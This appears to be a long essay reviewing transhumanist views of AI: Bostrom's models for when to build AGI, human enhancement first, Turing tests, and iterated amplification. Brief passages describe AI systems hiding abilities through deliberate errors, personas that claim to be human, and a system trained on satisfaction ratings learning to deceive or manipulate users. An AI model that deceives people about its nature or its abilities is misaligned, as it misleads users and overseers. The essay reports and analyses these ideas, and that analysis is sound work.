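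To describe what flourishing includes, Laukkonen and colleagues draw on research on physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. None of these requires a longer lifespan or a brain implant. The researchers also want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what the system should help them pursue. A transhumanist could ask for help preparing for radical life extension, and her neighbour could ask for help accepting old age.

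This part of the proposal is surprisingly close to Lewis's view. Laukkonen and colleagues describe users who authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, as a smoker might ask for help losing the desire to smoke. The difference is that the smoker states her present goal herself, rather than having a machine infer it from a wiser version of her. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this with imposition, where somebody else defines the goals or enforces them on her behalf. They also warn that hidden assumptions about the good life could turn positive alignment into paternalism.

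They favour many centres of oversight instead of one, so they do not need humanity's wishes to converge. Another way to avoid defining the good life is to have an AI increase people's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. Neither approach would settle the dispute between Fred and Ruth, though, if Fred wanted the gene edit for everybody's children. User-authored goals are also limited to lives that people can imagine, which would trouble Bostrom. Positive alignment has less reach than indirect specification, but it gives an AI goals that people can recognise as their own.

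Laukkonen and colleagues' central empirical claim is that training a model towards good patterns may prevent failures such as flattery, which current methods deal with one at a time. They support this with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, but those studies concern patients, so they are weak evidence about language models. A more direct test would give some users a model trained only to avoid harm and others one also trained towards flourishing, then compare each group's progress months later on goals its members had written down at the start. The researchers would also need to check whether users had changed those goals and, if so, whether the model had persuaded them to.

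## When to build AGI: arguments for speed, delay and human enhancement first

People who agree on what an AGI should do can still disagree about when to build it. Two of Bostrom's conditions for the transhumanist project, global security and wide access, conflict on timing, and people who accept both have proposed timetables that differ by decades.

### Deaths while waiting

In his 2005 essay, Bostrom wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, or roughly 55 million a year, without access to the technologies that might have made them posthuman. He treated these deaths as a reason for speed "other things being equal", but other things are not equal if hurrying makes an existential catastrophe more likely. The essay offers no way to weigh the deaths against that risk.

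Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her, but without it she will probably die within months. He thinks this fits better than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is unharmed. Without superintelligence, people will keep dying, at a rate he puts at 170,000 a day, and he expects superintelligence to bring cures for disease and ageing.

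The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Let l be the years an average person has left without AGI, L the years she would have if AGI succeeds, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building AGI gives her an expected (1 − p)L years and never building it gives her l, so building is better when

p < 1 − l/L.

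Bostrom sets l at 40, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For L, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The formula then favours building at any risk below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 a person would otherwise have.

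This result depends heavily on how many years AGI would add to people's lives. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold would fall to 33% if AGI added only 20 years. It would also fall if people cared less about distant years than near ones. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which the paper treats as a medium value, the 97% becomes about 44%. The formula also rates a coin toss that either doubles your remaining life or ends it as equal to not tossing, though Bostrom admits few people would take that bet. He therefore adds versions in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

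Another weak point is the assumption that failure means death. Several readers who discussed the paper online objected that a powerful group might instead use AGI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten left people alive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as the good outcome is good, the threshold would drop to 88%. It would drop to 49% if every failure did this. Both thresholds are still high, so the objection does not overturn the case for eventually building AGI. It matters more for the timing, because it makes avoiding failure more valuable.

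### Build now or next year

Few people who want to delay AGI propose never building it. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a treaty against it with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long wait. It is more useful to compare building AGI now with building it later.

If AGI built today carries a 20% risk, each person has an 80% chance of reaching the long life. If developers wait a year and 1% of people die each year, each person has a 99% chance of surviving the wait, and their overall chance is 0.99 times one minus the new risk. This is higher than 80% if the new risk is below about 19.2%, so waiting improves that chance if a year of safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

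In Bostrom's own model, the risk must fall faster to justify waiting. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. At a 20% risk, waiting a year is then worthwhile only if that year's work cuts the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting.

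| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | build at once | build at once | build at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | build at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

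The 20% column is consistent with the break-even figure. Removing a tenth of the risk lowers it by two points in the first year, which is barely enough to justify waiting, so the best wait is short. Removing a hundredth lowers it by 0.2 points, which makes waiting a mistake. The best wait is also short when progress is fast, because the work is soon done.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed death rate. About 170,000 people die each day in a population of about eight billion, which is a little under 0.8% a year. This is far below the assumed 2.5% because most people alive today are not old. With a rate of 1%, the same model gives a best wait of more than eight years, instead of eight months, for an AGI whose risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. People alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, which would shorten that wait somewhat. Even so, some of Bostrom's shortest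 delays depend considerably on a simplified assumption about mortality.

His more elaborate model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between its completion and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can examine the finished system and use it to help them, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then drops to 25% a year for another year before returning to 5%. The best pause lasts a little over nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

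When decision-makers can also speed up the first stage, the best plan in the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20%, is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and release it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan follows from the scenario's numbers, but they assume a burst of progress that nobody has measured. If examining the finished system taught researchers little, they would have given up years of preparation without much benefit.

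The advice also requires somebody who has a finished AGI, and competitors close behind, to leave it unreleased. Bostrom considers how such a person should respond to new evidence by modeling a series of safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so the tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at release from 20.2% to 17.3%, which is still about a one in six chance of killing everybody.

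Bostrom is more worried than many advocates of delay about what a pause would do in practice. If it came too early, people might lose patience before it could help. Research could move into military programmes or to less careful countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, though he thinks such leads are only a few months.

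Even on Bostrom's premises, no single date suits everyone. An 80-year-old with a failing heart may have no later chance, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time. But an early launch also puts the 20-year-old's life at risk.

A medical breakthrough could change the calculation more than any of these factors. Bostrom says that if ordinary research were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when the risk had become very small. One reader complained that he models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, since a treatment for ageing would also meet much of the transhumanist demand for longer lives without the risk of launching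 AGI. Bostrom told another reader, who had argued for cryonics, that progress in longevity medicine would be an even better way to make a later launch optimal, though it has so far been slow.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom had argued for nearly the opposite priority in his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If people could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives, which is a reason for haste. He thought avoiding extinction mattered more, because the stars will last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of even one billion years is 10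 million years.

The two moral premises lead to different conclusions because a year of waiting involves different losses under each. If the concern is people alive today, the main loss is the share of them who die that year, and nobody born later makes up for it. If future people count equally, others will take the place of those who die, and the main danger is that a war, a pandemic or another disaster ends humanity in the meantime.

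If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure. If safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best wait on this view is about 29 years, which brings the risk at launch to just under 1%. Bostrom's basic model for existing people recommends launching after eight months, at a risk of nearly 19%.

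The longer view does not support waiting forever, because giving up advanced technology for good might itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and other dangers accumulate while people wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed those dangers against the risk from AGI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always help, since making AGI slightly safer could be just enough to tempt these people to deploy it.

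The person-affecting premise drew the most criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One reader asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. By the simple formula, they should have risked everyone's life on any scheme with more than a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong reason not to let the premise decide policy alone.

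Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation misses much of what existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also want to save their parents, which favours an earlier date. This addresses the point about children, but he left people's desire that the world not end for a possible later analysis. He also said that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct overall, and would give it only some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of ethical theories.

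Kulveit expected readers to drop such qualifications and cite the paper as a general case for acceleration. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he noted that a pause might make sense at the very end. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also read it as accelerationist. In *Full speed ahead*, he admires Bostrom's earlier work but calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but his slogan sounds like advice.

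### Making people smarter first

Another option is to use the delay to make people more intelligent before they build superintelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is an early source of this idea. It describes two paths to superhuman minds, artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification. By amplification, Vinge mainly meant computers, networks and interfaces that make their users more capable. He thought this path might be easier than AI but not safe, because amplified people would still have the competitive instincts that evolution gave them.

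Recent supporters of enhancing humans first rely more on biology. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, followed eventually by a careful transition that highly intelligent, genetically enhanced people would help to guide. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025), they explain that these people would not need to become superintelligent themselves, only clever enough to *build* an aligned superintelligence instead of growing one. Developers now grow AI systems by training them on large amounts of data, without designing or fully understanding the resulting mechanisms.

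Enhanced people might also go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a weak form of this objection, since any group can have bad incentives and the consequences would be much worse if the group were building superintelligence. They expect the problem to be manageable if the researchers are already visibly altruistic and their intelligence increases slowly. People have long experience of raising and judging other people, but none of raising superintelligent machines. However, visible altruism is imperfect evidence of character, particularly when appearing altruistic can qualify someone for enormous power.

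The standard objection to enhancing humans first is that biology is too slow. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* estimates that a child born today through embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos by their genes, would not be a working researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which is too late if AGI arrives within 15. According to the same commenter, the post's answer is that bringing enhancement forward by 10 years would still reduce existential risk over a horizon of 40 to 50 years. That helps only if AGI is a long way off or governments delay it.

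*FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* gives a reason to doubt forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Reprogenetics is the use of genetic technology in reproduction. The paper argues that current AI systems gained most of their abilities by copying knowledge that people had already worked out, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence of progress in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It concludes that nobody should be very confident that researchers already have most of the ideas AGI needs. This is a fair reason not to be certain that AGI is near, but it does not make a late arrival likely. The premise that people are still far ahead of AI in fluid intelligence also needs checking against each new generation of models.

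Yudkowsky and Soares answer more directly, because their ban is meant to create the time that enhancement needs. The difficulty then becomes political rather than biological, since governments would have to enforce the ban for decades, despite the incentives to cheat that Bostrom describes, and keep it from becoming permanent.

If the whole plan took 30 years, nearly 1.9 billion people would also die in the meantime at the present rate. On Bostrom's assumptions about mortality and longer life, people alive today could gain from such a wait only if building AGI now carried a risk of catastrophe above about one half. At a risk of 95%, they would gain even if the enhanced researchers still had a 90% chance of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain, so they could defend their plan on Bostrom's own moral premise. They therefore disagree with him largely about how dangerous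 AGI is and whether ordinary researchers can make it safer.

Faster enhancement methods would shorten the delay. Gene therapy in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, though Yudkowsky regards it as a long shot. Brain interfaces might be quicker still. Such work receives far less funding than companies spend on AI. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic programme, planned to give $2–4 million that year to organisations working on human self-enhancement and empowerment. The post lists genetics, brain interfaces and gene editing in the brain among the relevant fields.

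Enhancing humans first also raises a problem of consent. Unlike an adult offered a brain implant, an embryo can't refuse selection, and a child expected to save the world would grow up under unusual pressure. The *Declaration* defends personal choice about enhancement, which fits treatments for willing adults much better than a plan to produce a generation of researchers.

### The range of transhumanist positions

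Transhumanists' views on AI run from enthusiasm to calls for a ban. Goertzel is near the optimistic end because he thinks the existential risk is low and the likely benefits are very large. Effective accelerationists, a loose movement that began on Twitter, go further and want technology to advance as fast as possible. Their case relies on trust that progress solves the problems it creates, so it is little help in estimating p. Some writers even welcome machines replacing humanity. On that view, human extinction would be a weaker reason for delay.

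Others accept that the danger is serious but would still build AGI, either because they value the benefits enough to take the risk or because they expect less careful developers to build it if they don't. People can hold the second view without thinking the gamble is good for humanity. A company, for example, might believe that everyone should wait but still build AGI if its competitors won't wait.

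Bostrom has argued for both caution and speed. Yudkowsky, who took part in transhumanist discussions from his youth, now wants AGI development to stop, but still hopes for enhanced humans and, eventually, a friendly superintelligence. Technoprogressives, who combine transhumanism with concern for equality and public safety, usually want governments to manage the risks so that more people can enjoy the benefits.

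The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism with several related movements, including rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They are right that these movements share members and ideas, and transhumanists did much of the early work on AI safety. But the label covers both effective accelerationists and Yudkowsky, so readers can infer little from it about what a person thinks governments should do.

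Many people do not want biological immortality. One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that religious and conservative people often regard it with horror, and asked whose preferences the calculation should use. Kulveit similarly noted that the surgical analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis can help her make it. But with superintelligence, the patient is everyone on Earth, and a person who declines life extension still bears the risk when somebody else launches one.

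## Imitating human behaviour, and using imitation to extend human judgement

Most current AI systems begin training by imitating what people have written. Imitation entered the field much earlier, as a way to test machines.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Most later experimenters have simplified the game so that a machine and a person both claim to be human.

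Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. The conversation is typed so that the interrogator can't judge by appearance or voice, and the questions can be about anything from sonnets to chess. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing does not remark on the error, but he explains later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A machine that excels at the game must therefore hide some of the abilities that would make it useful.

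Turing also saw that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that people can't think. A machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass for a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but said it need not worry us if a machine did play well. He meant success to count in a machine's favour, but did not treat failure as proof that it couldn't think.

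The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that nobody can check what even another person feels or knows, so we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. An examiner judges whether a student understands a sonnet by her answers to questions about it, and Turing saw no reason to treat a machine differently.

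*Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, a commentary on Turing's paper, reports that his friend Robin Gandy said Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. That may be why it leaves out details that an experimenter needs, such as how many games to play. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, though people often take the figure for the pass mark. Turing's criterion was the interrogator's error rate in the game between a man and a woman.

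### Recent tests

The best-known modern result comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released it as a preprint in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version. In the preprint, 126 students and 158 paid online participants took part in five-minute games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. A system indistinguishable from a person would win half its games.

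Some systems received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona to play, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | Persona | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
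| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in almost three out of four games with the persona, but lost nearly two thirds of its games without it. Part of the credit therefore belongs to the researchers who wrote the persona, though it is hard to say how much.

Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, which means the machine would win at least 30% of its games. GPT-4.5 won 36% even without a persona. It is less clear whether any of these systems meets his original criterion, because Jones and Bergen compared their win rates with chance, not with the win rates of men pretending to be women.

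In the two-party version of the test, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. This is easier for the machine because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a pass rate of 77% for GPT-4o in this version, compared with 71% for people, so interrogators mistook real people for machines 29% of the time. *Who are you?* describes a much larger two-party experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against bots.

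In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), an independent team in Finland, looked for a setting where the machine would fail. They ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do poorly, since its training data presumably contained much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns. To reduce their own influence on the result, the researchers asked the model to write its own persona.

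In 36 games, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong answers from the right ones and divide by the total, which gives 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passed because this score did not differ significantly from 0. This rule is generous in a small study, because differences are harder to detect with fewer games. Their figures are compatible with a true score from about –0.3 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three. The researchers also matched the length of the model's answers to the human's, which removed one clue.

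The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the answer, and they were right in only two. They did better when they used what they knew about chatbots' weaknesses. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue because outsiders revealed themselves by how they wrote, and judges kept relying on it with machines, where it no longer worked.

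This suggests that the outcome depends on the judges' beliefs as well as the machine's abilities, so a model that passes this year might fail next year with judges who know its usual patterns. The outcome also depends on the subject. In an earlier test with rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that a model could reproduce the sport's facts and slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

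Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) looked beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and predicting where people will look in a picture. The range of tasks matters because a persona full of slang is little help with a task like predicting gaze.

### Learning to predict human text

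A language model is a program that estimates which token, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. In training, the program receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is –ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the human author wrote next.

Suppose a medical note begins "The patient was short of" and continues with "breath". A model that gave "breath" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that gave it 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, then repeats this on more text an enormous number of times.

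The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If doctors who see a certain set of symptoms write "asthma" 70% of the time and "heart failure" 30% of the time, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that predicts 90% and 10% has a higher average penalty of 0.76, even if all of these patients have asthma. At this stage, developers train the model to reproduce human behaviour, including the mistakes people make.

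### Why imitation can go beyond human level

Such a system can do better than the people it learned from if the developer has it always give the answer it predicts is most likely, rather than vary its answers as people do. If all the patients in the example have asthma, this system is right every time, though the average doctor is right only 70% of the time. This method removes only mistakes that differ from one doctor to another, so the system is wrong every time where most doctors make the same mistake.

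Predicting a text can also require more skill than writing it did. A published case report might describe a patient's symptoms and scan, then give the result of a biopsy. The doctor who wrote it copied the result from the laboratory's findings, but the model has to predict it from the symptoms and the scan, which she might have been unable to do. A model may not acquire this skill, and the scan may not contain the answer. But the training penalty keeps falling as the model's predictions improve, even once they are better than the author's would have been.

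Developers can then move away from imitation altogether. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions or answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on whether the system won a game or whether a program it wrote runs correctly, with no reward for resembling a person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and came to play far better than people.

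The Turing test gives a small example of a machine outdoing the people it imitates. A perfect copy of Jones and Bergen's human participants would have won half its games, but GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73%. The persona probably gave it the traits that interrogators look for in a person, which real people had no reason to display so reliably. The test measures how human a machine seems to interrogators, rather than how accurately it copies people.

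Reinforcement learning is also limited, because somebody must be able to compute the score. A computer can check who won a game of Go, but not whether a hospital's ten-year plan is wise, and the plan's results will come too late to guide much training.

### Whether machines should be like people

The best argument for building human-like machines is that people can explain what they want to such machines. A doctor can ask a system that has learned from human text to keep a patient comfortable, without defining comfort as a range of temperatures and heart rates. This eases the problem Yudkowsky described, in which programmers write down ten human values and omit the other 235. The system has also learned how people talk about privacy, promises and embarrassment, so programmers don't have to remember to list them.

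However, a model that can describe a norm does not necessarily follow it. The same training enables it to continue a kind letter or a swindler's. Training on human text gives a model a good grasp of human values, but developers still have to get it to act on them.

The text also contains human faults. If doctors tend to take some patients' pain less seriously than others', their notes will reflect this, and a system that learns from the notes will probably do the same in every hospital that buys it. An AI that closely imitates a worker can also take over her job, which is why the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the pursuit of human-like AI the "Turing Trap". Resemblance to humans also encourages trust. The Finnish judges took casual language as evidence of a person, and a lonely patient might come to see a system that uses it as a friend.

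*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) raises another objection, that similar behaviour is poor evidence of a similar mind. An artificial system might answer like a person while working quite differently, and if it formed its own aims, its values could diverge steadily from human ones. Dolgikh proposes testing instead how consistently a system succeeds when its inputs change slightly. When he scrambled a simple puzzle about which of three made-up things was smaller, the GPT model he tried could make little sense of it. He admits that this was only a quick experiment, and a failure from 2024 is weak evidence about later models. His warning about diverging values also depends on machines forming their own aims, which the puzzle doesn't test. Testing for consistency is still a good idea, because a system that has only memorised what good reasoning looks like should do worse when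 the wording changes.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) adapts Turing's game so that people are no longer the standard of intelligence. One AI model tries to convince another that they are both the same type of model. Before the game, the imitator can question a separate copy of the other model without a time limit. The game measures skill at imitation, but it is no better than Turing's version at showing whether a system is useful to anyone.

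### Suleyman's case against artificial persons

In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that convincingly appear conscious. He wrote, "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suleyman's main fear is that many people will become convinced that their AI systems are conscious and will campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. He considers this dangerous, so he wants developers to build systems that are as useful as possible while showing as few signs of consciousness as possible. In his view, a system should always present itself as an AI and should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live independently of people.

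This is almost the reverse of the instructions in a Turing test. The persona that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish experiment included an instruction to claim to be human if asked. Jones and Bergen's results also partly support Suleyman against Turing's reply to Jefferson. Turing wanted to judge a machine by its conversation, as an examiner judges a student. But a written description of a character doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%, and nobody would suppose that it changed the model's inner life to the same degree. If a page of instructions can make a model's conversation so much more convincing, conversation is weaker evidence than Turing thought.

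People who take AI welfare seriously would object that Suleyman assumes the answer to an open question. Before his essay appeared, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues had argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of consciousness. If they are right, teaching a model never to mention suffering might hide a real harm without reducing it.

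A model's complaints are poor evidence of feeling, as Suleyman could point out, because it learned to write about pain from people who felt it. The same is true of its denials. If developers can train a system to say either thing, researchers will need other evidence, such as how the system processes information. Suleyman's advice makes sense for commercial products, where a false impression of feeling could mislead many customers, but it is not a reason to stop investigating whether a model feels anything. Transhumanists who share the *Declaration*'s concern for artificial minds have a particular reason to keep investigating.

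### Imitating a person who has help

A system can also imitate human judgement without pretending to be a person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train AI on tasks that no individual can perform or even judge, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. They worried that developers would use an easy measure instead. A system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction, for example, might learn to deceive or manipulate people into giving it high ratings.

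Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. The person takes a question that is too hard for her, splits it into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of the assistant, and combines the replies into an answer. This step is called amplification because she and the copies can do more together than she can alone. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model to give the team's final answers directly. She then uses copies of the new model as her assistants, and the cycle repeats.

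*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the same idea in terms of a model, M. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M, and imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Each time M improves, the human using it can give better answers, so the target that M is trained to imitate improves too.

### Two rounds with ten assistants

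Suppose the hospital doctor wants to know why a patient has become short of breath, but has no time to read the patient's 100-page record. Her first assistant, A0, can answer simple questions about a single page, such as whether it mentions a new drug or a change in breathing.

In the first round, she takes a ten-page chapter of the record and gives one page to each of ten copies of A0. One copy finds a new heart drug in March, another finds a cough in May, and the rest find nothing relevant. She puts these findings in order and writes a short summary of the chapter. She does this for many chapters from many patients' records, and the developers train a new model, A1, to produce her summaries directly, so that it can handle ten pages as well as A0 could handle one.

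In the second round, she splits the whole record among ten copies of A1, giving each copy one chapter. Reading their summaries side by side, she sees that the patient's breathing got worse a few weeks after every increase in the dose of the heart drug, a pattern that no single chapter showed. She concludes that the drug is the likely cause. Once the developers have enough examples of this kind, they train A2 to go straight from a 100-page record to a conclusion like hers.

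| Round | Team | Pages covered | Doctor's decisions that the answer imitates | Page readings that the answer imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor and ten copies of A0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | doctor and ten copies of A1 | 100 | 11 | 100 |

The 11 in the second row is her own decision plus one for each of the ten copies of A1. A third round would cover 1,000 pages and imitate 111 of her decisions, because each copy would then imitate a doctor who had ten assistants. After six rounds there would be 111,111 decisions, which is why Christiano and colleagues write that the final system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

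A2's answers are meant to reflect her judgement. She decided which findings mattered and how to weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects, and the model learned those values along with the medical knowledge. Like CEV, iterated amplification aims at wiser judgements than people make now. But CEV requires an AI to work out what people would conclude after thinking they haven't done, whereas in iterated amplification a person does some of the extra thinking herself, with help, and the model learns from her decisions.

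### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the system receives a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 steps. The question is easy to split, because you can find where an item lands after 20 steps by asking where it lands after ten, then where that item lands after ten more. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

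A short program, rather than a person, played the human role and split each question in a fixed way. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate this program, so they would not have to consult it for every question. Avoiding those consultations would matter a great deal if the human role were filled by an expert whose time was expensive, such as a doctor.

They compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five problems without seeing the correct answers to the full questions. It was at worst modestly slower and needed about twice as much computing per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the replies.

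This is good evidence that the cycle can work, which was not obvious beforehand, because the model starts by giving random answers and learns from a team made up largely of copies of itself. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. They chose problems with known answers so that they could check the results, but the method is meant for questions without known answers.

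### Compounding errors and indivisible thoughts

One objection is that mistakes build up. If A0 reads each page correctly 99% of the time and the doctor needs every page to be right, her chance of a correct ten-page summary is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, and for the 100-page record it is about 37%. Training makes this a little worse, because a model that imitates a team is usually slightly less accurate than the team. The 2018 experiments show the same effect on a small scale. At each stage, the model was less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on deeper questions than the model had been on the shallower questions needed to answer them.

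The doctor can reduce this risk by asking three copies about each page and taking the majority answer. If the copies made independent mistakes, her chance of getting all 100 pages right would rise from 37% to about 97%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking again may only produce the same wrong answer. She would do better to ask questions whose answers can be checked against each other, such as whether the drug on one page appears in the pharmacy bill on another. The method survives the objection, but the number of useful rounds depends on how well people can catch errors, and the experiments did not test that.

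A deeper objection is that some thinking can't be split up. Suppose the cause of the patient's illness shows only in faint signs spread over 30 pages, and no sign is worth mentioning alone. Each copy of A0 would leave out the sign it found, so the doctor would never learn that there was a pattern to look for. A colleague who read the whole record might notice the pattern without being able to explain how.

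Christiano and colleagues answer that the splitting need not be efficient. Even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the next model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so a later copy can follow up what an earlier one found. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting ambitions, which the copies don't have. The trained model may also find a way to treat the problem as a whole, rather than reasoning in the pieces it learned from.

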